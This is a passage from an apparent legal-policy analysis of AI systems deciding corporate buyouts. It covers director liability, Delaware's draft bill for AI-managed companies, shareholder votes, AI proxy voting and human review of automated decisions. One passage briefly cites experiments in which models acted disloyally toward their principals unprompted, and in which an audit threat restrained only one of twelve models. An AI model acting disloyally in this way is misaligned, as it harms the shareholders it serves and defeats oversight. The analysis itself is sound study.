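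Blame is hard to assign when no person made the final decision. An insurer can compensate shareholders without anyone admitting a mistake, and few shareholders would be satisfied with blaming software. But directors who installed an untested system or ignored its earlier errors are still at fault. If they chose and supervised it carefully and it still misjudged an unusual offer, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true of a careful board whose decision turns out badly.

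Deterrence works only on someone who cares about the threat. In the Bank of Italy experiments, the prospect of an audit restrained one of twelve older models. The threat of penalties could still make the people who own, supply or choose the system test it properly. How much deterrence a company would lose by replacing its human decision-makers depends on the penalties directors face now.

### What directors actually pay

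Directors of a Delaware company have several protections against paying damages. One is the exculpation clause, which the legislature allowed after Van Gorkom and which a company can put in its charter to shield directors from damages for carelessness. Since 2022, section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code has let companies protect senior officers too, though not against claims by the company or on its behalf. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing breaches of the law or a deal that gave the director an improper personal benefit. It also does not stop a court from blocking a merger.

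Indemnity is the company's promise to pay a director's legal costs and, in many cases, damages or a settlement. Delaware allows it if the director acted in good faith. But when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company may cover only the director's legal costs and not the damages, because it would be paying those to itself. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can pay them instead, up to the policy's limit. Companies can also buy separate insurance for outside directors that remains available when managers have behaved badly.

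For *Outside Director Liability*, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched court rulings and the press and interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers, brokers, pension funds and regulators. Excluding insider trading, they found thirteen cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything themselves, even legal fees. Ten concerned failures of oversight, two concerned self-dealing or disloyalty, and one concerned the directors' own pay. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some older payments.

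The best-known payments followed the bankruptcies of WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million and ten Enron directors paid $13 million to settle investors' claims, plus $1.5 million in a case about Enron's pension plans. Black, Cheffins and Klausner concluded that a well-insured director faces a serious risk mainly in a "perfect storm", when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, investors have a large or unusually strong securities claim, and the people most at fault are rich enough to be worth pursuing. This combination should be even rarer after a buyout, because the target is usually solvent and the buyer normally takes over its promises to indemnify the old directors.

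Later evidence is more limited but mostly consistent with the earlier findings. The D&O Diary's *The Myth of Outside Director Liability* (2015) describes a follow-up study that found no payments by outside directors in suits filed between 2006 and 2010, although some cases were still open. Klausner (2013) reports that insurance paid a substantial part of the settlement in a large majority of securities class actions from those years. Cheffins and Black, in *Outside Director Liability Across Countries*, found that the risk to outside directors was also very low in other countries.

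Two large settlements are exceptions. Six former directors of the software company Peregrine Systems agreed to settle claims for $55.95 million, and Mondaq (2009) reported that a large part was likely to come from one or more directors' personal assets. Five outside directors of Just for Feet, a bankrupt shoe retailer, agreed to pay $41.5 million in 2006 and 2007, when only $100,000 of the company's insurance remained. Both disputes began before 2006, so they do not contradict the follow-up study. Both companies had also collapsed, which fits the "perfect storm" account.

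In a policy paper from the same year, also called *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner argue that there are good reasons to keep personal liability near zero, since too much fear of lawsuits could keep qualified people off boards and make those who serve too cautious. They observe that markets and politicians have restored that position whenever something threatened it. But if the law protects careless directors this thoroughly from paying, the prospect of their paying cannot be a strong reason to require human deciders.

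### What directors still have to fear

Defenders of human boards can reply that directors always had more to fear from other harms than from losing money. *Outside Director Liability* itself lists time, aggravation and damage to reputation as the main harms of a lawsuit for directors who perform badly. The Krafton ruling, for example, made public the private motives of Krafton's chief executive, and an Australian judge barred Star Entertainment's former chief executive from managing companies. Directors can also face action from regulators, and the D&O Diary notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission occasionally pursues outside directors.

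Directors may also be more careful than the record of payments justifies, because they overestimate their risk of liability. The D&O Diary cites surveys in which most directors thought this risk had increased and a substantial number had considered resigning over it. Such fear can also lead a board to take the wrong precautions, such as collecting another fairness opinion when it should be questioning the forecast.

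Breach of the duty of loyalty is the most important remaining source of liability, since no exculpation clause covers it. A director who steers a sale to a favoured bidder can owe damages personally, unless the deal qualifies for one of the safe harbours created in 2025. Letting an AI system make the decision would not necessarily remove that liability. Managers who lowered a forecast to bring down the price would have breached their own duty whether a board or an AI system accepted the offer.

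The harder case is a system that acts disloyally without anyone telling it to, as models did in Anthropic's experiments. Shareholders seeking damages for disloyalty would have to show that a person had acted disloyally or in bad faith, and there might be no such person. Directors could be liable if they had consciously ignored warnings about the system, because Delaware courts treat a deliberate failure of oversight as bad faith. If there had been no warnings, shareholders could claim carelessness at most, and an exculpation clause would normally defeat that claim. They would then have fewer people to sue than if a disloyal director had done the same thing.

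### The liability rules for an AI-managed company

Delaware's draft AIC bill is the most detailed attempt so far to determine who pays when an AI agent runs a business. Its rules mostly protect outsiders who deal with the company, but they show how a legislature might approach the problem.

Claims such as fraud depend on what someone knew and intended. Section 81-103 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC could perhaps rebut these presumptions, but the draft does not explain how.

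The rule on knowledge could apply very broadly. A model trained on much of the public internet may contain some trace of an old lawsuit against a supplier, even if the lawsuit never came up in its work on a contract. A human manager could plausibly claim never to have heard of it, but the AIC would have to argue that the agent could not have derived the fact, which would be difficult to show for a large model. This makes it easier to win a case against the AIC, but the AIC may still not have enough money to pay.

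Whether an AIC can pay for a wrong decision depends on its capital. The member (the AIC's owner) must put in enough cash or near-cash at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and must add more when necessary to keep it so. The AIC must be a going concern with enough capital for its business, and must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum that the secretary of state sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash. The draft gives no figure for this minimum.

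Under Section 81-303, the AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. Victims cannot hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's tool or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. The member is liable, however, for using the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, or for allowing business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include conduct that the person should have known was illegal.

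These exceptions depend on what the member did. If the agent invents a fraud by itself, section 81-103 presumes that the agent intended it, and the AIC is liable. But it is not obvious that the member *used* the AIC to commit it, so the victim may have no claim beyond the company's capital.

The member's duties of loyalty and care under section 81-405 may not close the gap. A member who left a dangerous agent running could be in breach, but section 81-702 lets only the member sue in the AIC's name, so the person who owes the duties also controls the right to enforce them. A later owner could sue an earlier one, and a court-appointed receiver might be able to sue too, though the draft is unclear on this. The duties have a more definite effect on indemnity, since the AIC must normally reimburse a member for liabilities that come with the role, but not for those that arise from breaching the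 duties.

### A loss larger than the capital

Suppose the secretary of state sets the minimum at $1 million. An AIC that buys small manufacturing businesses holds $3 million in cash and owes nothing. Its agent signs and then breaks a contract to buy a factory, and a court awards the seller $10 million. The AIC can pay $3 million, which leaves $7 million unpaid.

The member will argue that the shield in section 81-303 applies because the AIC held three times the minimum when the agent signed. The seller can reply that $3 million was never "sufficient capital" for a business that made commitments on this scale. The draft gives little guidance on what is sufficient, so a court would have to decide, probably after hearing expert witnesses on both sides.

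The seller can also rely on the duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalized. The award raises the AIC's liabilities to $10 million, so its assets must now exceed $11 million. It has $3 million, so the member must add a little more than $8 million. Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the AIC for that contribution and lets a creditor enforce it on the AIC's behalf. On this reading, the seller collects the full $10 million, and limited liability barely protects the member, because any loss large enough to exhaust the capital also triggers a duty to replace it.

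The member would answer that section 81-303 rules out personal liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so creditors cannot use the duty to add capital to collect those debts indirectly. The seller would say that this section protects people only from liability that comes solely from being a member, whereas section 81-403 creates a separate obligation. The seller's reading gives a purpose to creditors' right to enforce contributions, but it is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' promise of limited liability. The member could also dissolve the AIC as soon as the dispute began, and the draft does not say whether the duty to add capital would then continue. The legislature ought to settle this before passing the bill, since $7 million of a $10 million loss depends on it.

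Winning the argument might not help the seller, because the member can be a Delaware company with few assets and limited liability of its own. Applicants to the trial must prove that they are adequately capitalized, but the draft appears to require no ongoing check of the member's own funds. A business could therefore put an ordinary shell company between itself and the AIC if the committee that admits applicants failed to notice or object.

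None of these rules would do much for shareholders if an AI system sold their company too cheaply. If a listed company could one day hire an AIC to decide on offers, capital of $1 million would cover less than 1% of the $117 million loss in the earlier example. To be useful, the minimum capital would have to rise with the size of the deal.

### The critics and the sponsors' reply

Several law professors doubt that the draft deals adequately with harm. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia says there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout AI-governed companies could cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worries about "outsourcing liability". According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker of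 the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the liability shield is too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry's role in the plan. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Two days later TechSpot reported that the governor's office was reviewing the letter. Delaware's Department of State had earlier declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai, the company working with it on the plan, or what written agreements they had.

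In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would at first do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. A legal identity would let an algorithm hold property and trade while hiding that it was an algorithm. LoPucki doubted that regulation could stop this, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and companies can easily move between jurisdictions, which compete for their fees.

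The Delaware draft deals fairly well with the worry about hiding. An AIC must put "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, file a public certificate saying that an AI agent manages it, and name its member. During the trial, the member must be able to shut the agent down. The draft does not address the worry about competition, which Delaware's interest in the fees makes more serious. If the draft's capital rules proved expensive, another state could offer cheaper ones.

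The sponsors reply that refusing to create AICs would not keep people in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite Nay's 2023 argument in *Science* that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in control. If that is right, the alternative to an AIC may be an ordinary LLC run by the same AI agent, with no minimum capital and no duty to log its actions. Patibanda-Sanchez, quoted by WHYY, also rejects the charge of shielding wrongdoers, saying, "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands". Lawrence Cunningham, who directs the University of Delaware's centre for corporate governance, thinks it would be irresponsible for the state to ignore the technology.

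The comparison with a bare LLC is the best part of this defence, because a log and some capital are better than neither. But many businesses can use AI agents while a person or company remains responsible for them. Quinn describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires employees. The shop's owner is presumably liable for it under ordinary law. An AIC would help a victim only if its rules let the victim recover more money than ordinary law does, and the draft is unclear on whether they would.

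A lawyer's newsletter, The Innovation Attorney, raises the narrower problem that keeping capital, keeping a log and warning customers that they are dealing with a test company does not settle whether a particular contract binds the AIC. The draft partly addresses this by making the manager an agent of the company and leaving general legal principles in force. But under those principles, the answer often depends on what authority the agent appeared to have. The draft also treats outsiders as knowing everything in the AIC's public filings, so a supplier that signed a contract outside the company's stated purpose might be unable to enforce it.

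### Other ways to make someone pay

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for companies that AI agents or robots could run without shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), a human would still be responsible for the company's debts. Creditors could pursue that person, but the person might not be able to pay, and a business might choose someone with no assets for the role.

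**The developer.** The developer is often rich and knows the most about the model's faults. Liability would give it a reason to fix a defect that affects thousands of users. But the developer of a general model usually knows nothing about the offer, the instructions or the forecasts, and it would be unfair to hold it liable for figures that managers had falsified. Its contracts will probably limit what it owes. Product liability law also offers shareholders little help. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates people for injury, property damage and lost data, not for a low sale price. Holding the developer liable would make more sense if it had sold a system specifically to judge buyout offers and had made claims about its accuracy.

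Holding a company liable for its AI system's decisions works well when the victim is a customer or supplier. In a buyout, however, the victims are the company's own shareholders. By the time they sue, the buyer usually owns the company and would bear the cost. This is fair if the buyer knew that the system was underpricing the company, since it would be giving back a gain. But a buyer that had done nothing wrong would expect such claims and offer less for the company, so the shareholders would be paying for their own protection.

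Directors who approved an AI system could be held liable for selecting or supervising it carelessly, even though they did not decide on the offer themselves. This would keep people responsible for the part of the process that still depended on human judgment. Under present law, an exculpation clause would protect directors from damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, so the legislature would have to make an exception for AI deciders. Directors would then face more personal risk for adopting a well-tested system than for making a bad decision themselves. Many would refuse to adopt one, which opponents of AI deciders might regard as an advantage. The reaction to *Van Gorkom* suggests that the legislature would repeal the exception after the first large judgment against directors.

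**Compulsory insurance.** The draft lets an AIC insure its member but does not require it. A legislature could require companies to buy insurance before letting a system decide on an offer, much as drivers must insure their cars. If an insurer put the chance of a $117 million error at 1%, the expected cost would be $1.17 million per deal. The premium would be somewhat higher, but still small compared with the price of the company. Insurers could also insist on tests that a company's managers might prefer to avoid, and charge more for systems that did badly on them.

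Insurers do not yet have the loss data to estimate that 1%, because AI systems have decided too few buyouts. Mistakes could also come all at once, since fifty companies that rely on one model might all sell too cheaply for the same reason, whereas directors of different companies usually make unrelated errors. An insurer would have to hold much more capital against that possibility, or cover only a few companies that use the same model.

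Each of these schemes also needs a definition of a wrong decision. Courts do not make directors pay merely because a sale turned out badly, and a higher share price two years later does not prove that an offer was too low. If AI deciders had to compensate shareholders for every low price, they would face a much stricter rule than boards do. Delaware already offers appraisal, the court valuation that some of Dell's shareholders sought. Shareholders who did not vote for a cash merger can use it, and the company pays them the fair value of their shares whether or not anyone was at fault. Appraisal would work the same way if an AI system had approved the deal.

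## Whether the shareholders' vote makes up for a decision made by AI

Shareholders can reject a merger that the board has approved. Supporters of AI decision-making can argue that the shareholders' vote therefore makes up for a decision made by AI. People may sell their own property on anyone's advice, or on a coin toss, so shareholders who know that an AI system judged the offer and still vote for it have accepted both the method and the price.

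The shareholders' vote can, at most, make up for an AI system's decision to accept a bad offer. Shareholders vote only on offers that the company has accepted. If the system wrongly refuses an offer, the company calls no meeting, and shareholders get a say only if the bidder makes them a tender offer. Even when they do vote, they consent only to one deal at one price, so someone who distrusts the system but likes $35 a share will vote yes.

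### What a vote cures in Delaware law

The leading case, *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (Strine, 2015), arose when the investment firm KKR bought KKR Financial Holdings, a listed company that financed KKR's buyouts and that a KKR affiliate managed under contract. KKR paid in its own shares, at a 35% premium. Some shareholders sued, claiming that KKR controlled the company, but KKR owned less than 1% of the shares and could not appoint any directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that if a deal is not subject to entire fairness and a fully informed, uncoerced majority of disinterested shareholders approves it, the business judgment rule applies to any later claim for damages, which usually ends the lawsuit.

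Strine reasoned that judges are badly placed to second-guess shareholders, who have money at stake and can protect themselves by voting no. Under the Corwin rule, a shareholder vote can even cure conflicts of interest on the board. In May 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed all claims over Vista Equity Partners' $4.6 billion purchase of the software company KnowBe4. *Delaware Chancery Dismisses KnowBe4 Take-Private Challenge* (Brauerman, Antonelli and Boos, 2026) calls the ruling notable for applying Corwin where directors' conflicts would otherwise have led to entire fairness review. If a vote can cure such conflicts, it can presumably also cure directors' careless reliance on an AI system.

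But a vote cannot replace the board's own resolution. Corwin also concerns suits for damages after closing. A shareholder who sues before closing can still ask a judge to stop the deal, which Strine described as the main purpose of enhanced scrutiny.

The shareholders' vote is less able to make up for a decision made by AI when a controlling shareholder takes the company private, because the 2025 safe harbours normally require a committee's approval too. If the committee merely passed on an AI system's answer, the minority's vote would not replace the work the committee had failed to do.

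Both protections can fail together, as they did in a recent case about conflicted insiders. Whole Earth Brands merged with a company controlled by Martin Franklin for $4.875 a share in cash. LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery let claims against two defendants proceed in August. At that early stage, the court found the safe harbours unavailable because the board had been grossly negligent in authorizing the merger and the vote was not fully informed. A board could lose both protections in the same way if it adopted an AI recommendation without studying it and then told shareholders that it had considered the offer carefully.

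### What shareholders would have to know about the AI

Under Corwin, the vote loses its effect if the company hid troubling facts about the directors' behaviour that would have mattered to a voter. Delaware courts have set aside the effect of several votes in recent years because of incomplete or misleading disclosure, according to Skadden's *Mind Your Disclosures* (2024). But in a case described in *A Decade Later, the Corwin Doctrine Still Packs a Knockout Punch* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the judge dismissed a "grab-bag" of complaints about disclosure, including one about the company's financial projections.

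No Delaware ruling appears to settle what a company must say about AI, but the rules on human advisers are a guide. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) held that minority shareholders of Inovalon, a health data company, had not been adequately informed because the proxy statement left out material facts about conflicts among the special committee's advisers. An AI supplier that also works for the bidder has a similar conflict. Shareholders would want to know about that conflict, who chose the system and who paid for it.

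Shareholders would also need to know what the system did. "The board used AI tools" could mean that the system checked spelling or that it decided to sell the company. If the directors followed the system's recommendation, the proxy statement should disclose that and the system's instructions. Delaware courts already expect a fair summary of the analysis behind a banker's fairness opinion, so an AI valuation should be disclosed with its forecasts, discount rate and results under other reasonable assumptions.

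The system's earlier answers may matter more than its final one. Suppose it rejected $31 a share on Monday, the managers lowered the forecast on Tuesday, and it accepted $31 on Wednesday. A proxy statement that accurately reported only Wednesday's answer would still badly mislead shareholders about the sale. If the company logs every run, it can easily disclose this sequence, and a shareholder's lawyer can easily prove any omission.

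Directors cannot tell shareholders what nobody knows, such as why an opaque system preferred one bid. They have to disclose the material facts they have, so if they admitted that they didn't know the system's reasons, the vote might well count as informed, even though neither the board nor the shareholders understood the recommendation. That would satisfy the argument from consent, but it weakens Strine's reason for deferring to the vote, which is that somebody with knowledge or money at stake has judged the deal.

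The vote must also be free of coercion, so that shareholders can decide on the merits of the deal. A company might announce that if they refused this offer, its AI system would accept the next one above a lower minimum without consulting them again. Even if the threat had no legal force, it could frighten them into accepting a price they thought too low.

### Votes that nobody casts individually

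Many real shareholders do not weigh the deal and then decide, as Strine's voter does. Few attend meetings, so most vote by proxy, instructing someone else to cast their votes. Retail investors vote only about 30% of their shares, compared with roughly 77% for institutions, according to figures cited in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026).

Institutions hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot, so many hire a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote and often handles the voting itself. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate this market. Brian Daly heads the division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that oversees fund managers. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, he said that many managers make the adviser's recommendation their default vote, which goes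 in automatically unless they make the effort to override it.

Daly traced the practice partly to regulators. In 1988 the Department of Labor said that voting was part of a pension manager's fiduciary duty. Managers came to believe that they had to vote on everything, and SEC staff letters, since withdrawn, indicated that they could avoid conflicts of interest by following an outside adviser. Daly also criticized the advisers on political grounds, accusing them of imposing social views on companies. But the account of funds following advisers by default applies equally to mergers, where one firm's opinion can decide many funds' votes.

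Companies can now automate retail votes too. ExxonMobil's programme was the first, in September 2025. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), ExxonMobil pointed out in its request to the SEC that Delaware and New Jersey law both permit voting instructions that never expire. A year later the SEC's staff cleared a Tesla version that other companies may copy. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* that shareholders who enrol can only tell Tesla to vote their shares as the board recommends. They can apply this instruction to every matter or exclude mergers and contested elections. Tesla submits the votes when it files its proxy statement, before shareholders receive it.

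A vote cast before the voter has seen the facts is hard to call informed. Companies can answer that participants may read the statement and change their votes before the meeting. *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), an SEC letter clearing a similar programme, relies on that right and on annual reminders. A court would have to decide whether a chance to read the statement is enough. These programmes were little used in the 2026 season, so the question may not arise soon. In October the SEC's staff added that, with some conditions, a programme could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, which might one day include an AI service's.

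Fund investors increasingly choose a voting policy as well. Vanguard's programme grew from 82,000 participants with $9 billion to 507,000 with $151.3 billion in the year to July 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Weighted by assets, 38% of selections were for a policy of voting with the board. These investors have chosen a general policy, but they have not decided on any particular merger.

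### AI voting and the fund manager's duty

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced ISS and Glass Lewis with Proxy IQ, an internal AI platform, for US votes. Fortune (2026) described this as the first such move by a major asset manager and put the business's client assets at more than $7 trillion. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Proxy IQ is therefore formally an adviser, but how much it decides in practice depends on how often the portfolio managers disagree with it.

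In the same speech, Daly encouraged this kind of tool and predicted that an AI agent could soon read hundreds of proxy statements and recommend votes almost for free. Daly added that people would have to review its output, and that it should not replace their judgment.

The manager is legally responsible for the vote. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in December 2026, restates that a manager with authority to vote must understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. The manager must investigate enough to ensure it is not relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and it must disclose its conflicts and obtain the client's consent to them. A manager that hires a proxy adviser should review how that firm handles conflicts. The next day, SEC chair Paul Atkins said that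 managers remain responsible when they use such firms and urged them to rely less on any single source, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

These duties are the same whether the recommendation comes from a firm or a program. A manager using AI would need some way to catch a misread merger agreement, especially when the vote is close or the client's stake is large. An internal platform also brings some conflicts of interest back into the manager's own company. JPMorgan's asset managers, for example, may have to vote on a merger that their colleagues in the investment bank are paid to advise on.

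The new guidance also lets managers of index funds, which hold a whole market instead of picking shares, agree with clients not to vote at all, even on mergers. In a merger, an unvoted share counts against the deal, so if funds holding 20% of the shares don't vote, the deal needs more than 62.5% of the rest. Other funds may use mirror voting, which means splitting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders do, without judging the deal themselves.

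Proxy advisers face stricter treatment. An executive order of December 2025 directed the SEC to consider requiring them to register as investment advisers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts. Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department, citing concerns about concentrated market power, has since withdrawn a 1987 letter that had protected ISS from antitrust action. The executive order also raised the question of whether funds that follow the same adviser might count as a group acting together. Regulators could ask the same about funds that follow the same AI model.

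### When AI systems stand on both sides of the vote

Take the management buyout described earlier, in which the managers' lowered forecast made $31 look like a good price for shares worth $33.33. This time the board's AI system only advises, and the directors adopt its recommendation to sell. The company has 50 million shares, so approval takes just over 25 million votes. Leaving aside any shares the managers own, the vote might go like this:

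| Shareholders | Shares (millions) | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that follow their AI platforms | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Retail investors with standing instructions | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Funds whose staff study the deal | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Funds that mirror other votes | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Shareholders who do not vote | 10.0 | – | – |

The merger passed with 30.6 million votes, or 61% of all shares, but the only people who studied it opposed it by four to one. The AI platforms decided the result, and they took their figures from a proxy statement based on the managers' forecast. The platforms' agreement with the board's system is therefore weak evidence that the price was right.

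Under Corwin, this vote would protect the directors from damages if the company had disclosed all material information. It probably would not if the managers had hidden the earlier forecast, but a shareholder would first have to discover this. The disclosure rule is the law's main check here, and the vote adds little because most voters had no separate source of information.

AI voting could work better than this. For every deal, a platform could compare the forecast with the company's past results and analysts' estimates, which few voting teams have time to do. JPMorgan also switched from advice that many funds share to its own, and ten funds using ten different systems would be a better check than ten funds following ISS. That advantage shrinks if the systems run on the same model and use only the proxy statement. Funds could also automate routine ballots and have a person decide on mergers,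 since the SEC's guidance allows managers to limit their voting to matters such as mergers.

Defenders of the vote can reply that any shareholder can vote no, and a large one can campaign against the deal, as activist funds sometimes do. In the example, the merger would fail if the platforms' shares split evenly, so a critic who persuaded a few fund managers to reconsider could stop it. This check works as long as some investors still do their own analysis and others can be persuaded to override a default.

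Selling the shares helps less, because once the deal is public they will probably trade close to $31, and a shareholder who sells gets roughly the price he or she objects to. The buyers of these shares are often funds that profit when mergers close, which gives them a strong reason to vote yes.

Appraisal could recover the missing $2.33 a share, but for someone with 1,000 shares that is $2,330 before legal costs. A fund with two million shares could seek about $4.7 million, which might justify a lawsuit. In most appraisal cases over listed shares, Delaware courts must also dismiss the claim unless the claimants together hold more than 1% of the class or shares worth over $1 million in the deal. People who invest through a fund must rely on it to bring the claim.

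Automatic voting can also remove the right to appraisal, which belongs only to shareholders who did not vote for the merger. An investor who once told a company to follow its board on everything would lose that right when the board backed a merger, unless they changed their vote in time. Investors can avoid this by leaving mergers out of the standing instruction, as the Exxon and Tesla programmes allow.

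## Whether human review does any work in regulated and fairness-sensitive businesses

An investor with a standing instruction votes on a merger without looking at it. Lenders, insurers, employers and health plans face a similar problem on a larger scale, because software sorts their applications or claims and an employee then signs off on the result. Lawmakers have often responded to worries about such software by requiring human involvement, so these businesses are the usual examples in arguments for human deciders. Researchers have studied what the human reviewers do.

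### Why these businesses are the usual examples

People who apply for a loan do not choose the bank's scoring system and usually cannot see how it works. If the system wrongly treats a gap in employment as a sign of default, it will harm every applicant with such a gap, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he or she handles. Discrimination by race or sex is unlawful in lending and hiring, and software can discriminate through stand-ins such as a postcode even when it has no data on applicants' race. The business often must also give a reason to the people it turns down.

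Supporters of human deciders argue that people affected by a decision should be able to put their case to someone who can change it. A person may notice that an applicant is unlike the cases the system was trained on, or that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, along with the usual concern about bias. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, calls human judgment indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

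These features support different remedies. An officer who reads one file at a time would have trouble noticing a pattern across ten thousand files, and a statistical check would find it faster. A business can give reasons for a decision that no human made if it knows what drove the system's output. Making an exception for an unusual case does require someone with discretion, but that person could hear an appeal instead of making the first decision.

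A buyout shares some of these features. Small shareholders and employees did not choose the board's AI system, and the directors owe shareholders reasons for their recommendation. But holders of the same class of shares normally get the same price, so the board has no individual applicants to hear and little opportunity to discriminate among shareholders by race or sex. A company also receives few offers, so a mistake is unlikely to repeat within it, though it could repeat across companies that use the same model. Unlike loan applicants, shareholders can vote on the deal and may be able to seek appraisal. However, a check before the decision is more valuable in a buyout because shareholders cannot easily undo a completed merger, while a rejected loan applicant can try another bank.

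### What the law requires of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

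Companies might try to avoid the rule by having one calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling matters for AI advisers in general because the court considered how much the score influenced the decision, regardless of who formally made it.

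Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. EU member states agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will negotiate next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the current text still applies.

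The AI Act is more specific about what the human must be able to do. It classes AI systems for recruitment, for assessing people's creditworthiness, and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the system's output and stop it. Businesses that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

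*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why the rule on automation bias will be hard to enforce. To show that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer, someone has to know what the unbiased result would have been. In hiring, the supplier and the employer may define fairness differently, so even the unbiased result is uncertain. The article concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove such bias.

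US credit law does not require a human to decide credit applications, but under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them of their right to ask for those reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to end liability under these rules for unintentional discrimination, but it did not propose changing the duty to give reasons.

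California has gone furthest towards requiring a human to make the decision. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Health plans may use AI in the process, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires the doctor reviewing a denial to exercise independent medical judgment and bars them from relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

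None of these laws is aimed at a board's decision on a buyout. Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data a company processes, and buyouts are not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. But the laws offer different models for regulating such a decision. Delaware's merger rule most resembles California's, because both reserve the decision for particular people.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

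In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor.

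This may make the reviewers look more careless than they were. The researchers had matched the candidates for quality, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie in any one scenario. The unfairness appeared only across many choices. An employer would have the same difficulty noticing it if each recruiter saw only a few applicants.

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each participant chose between applicants in twelve pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers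 told participants which kind of system they had, but participants were equally likely to follow either.

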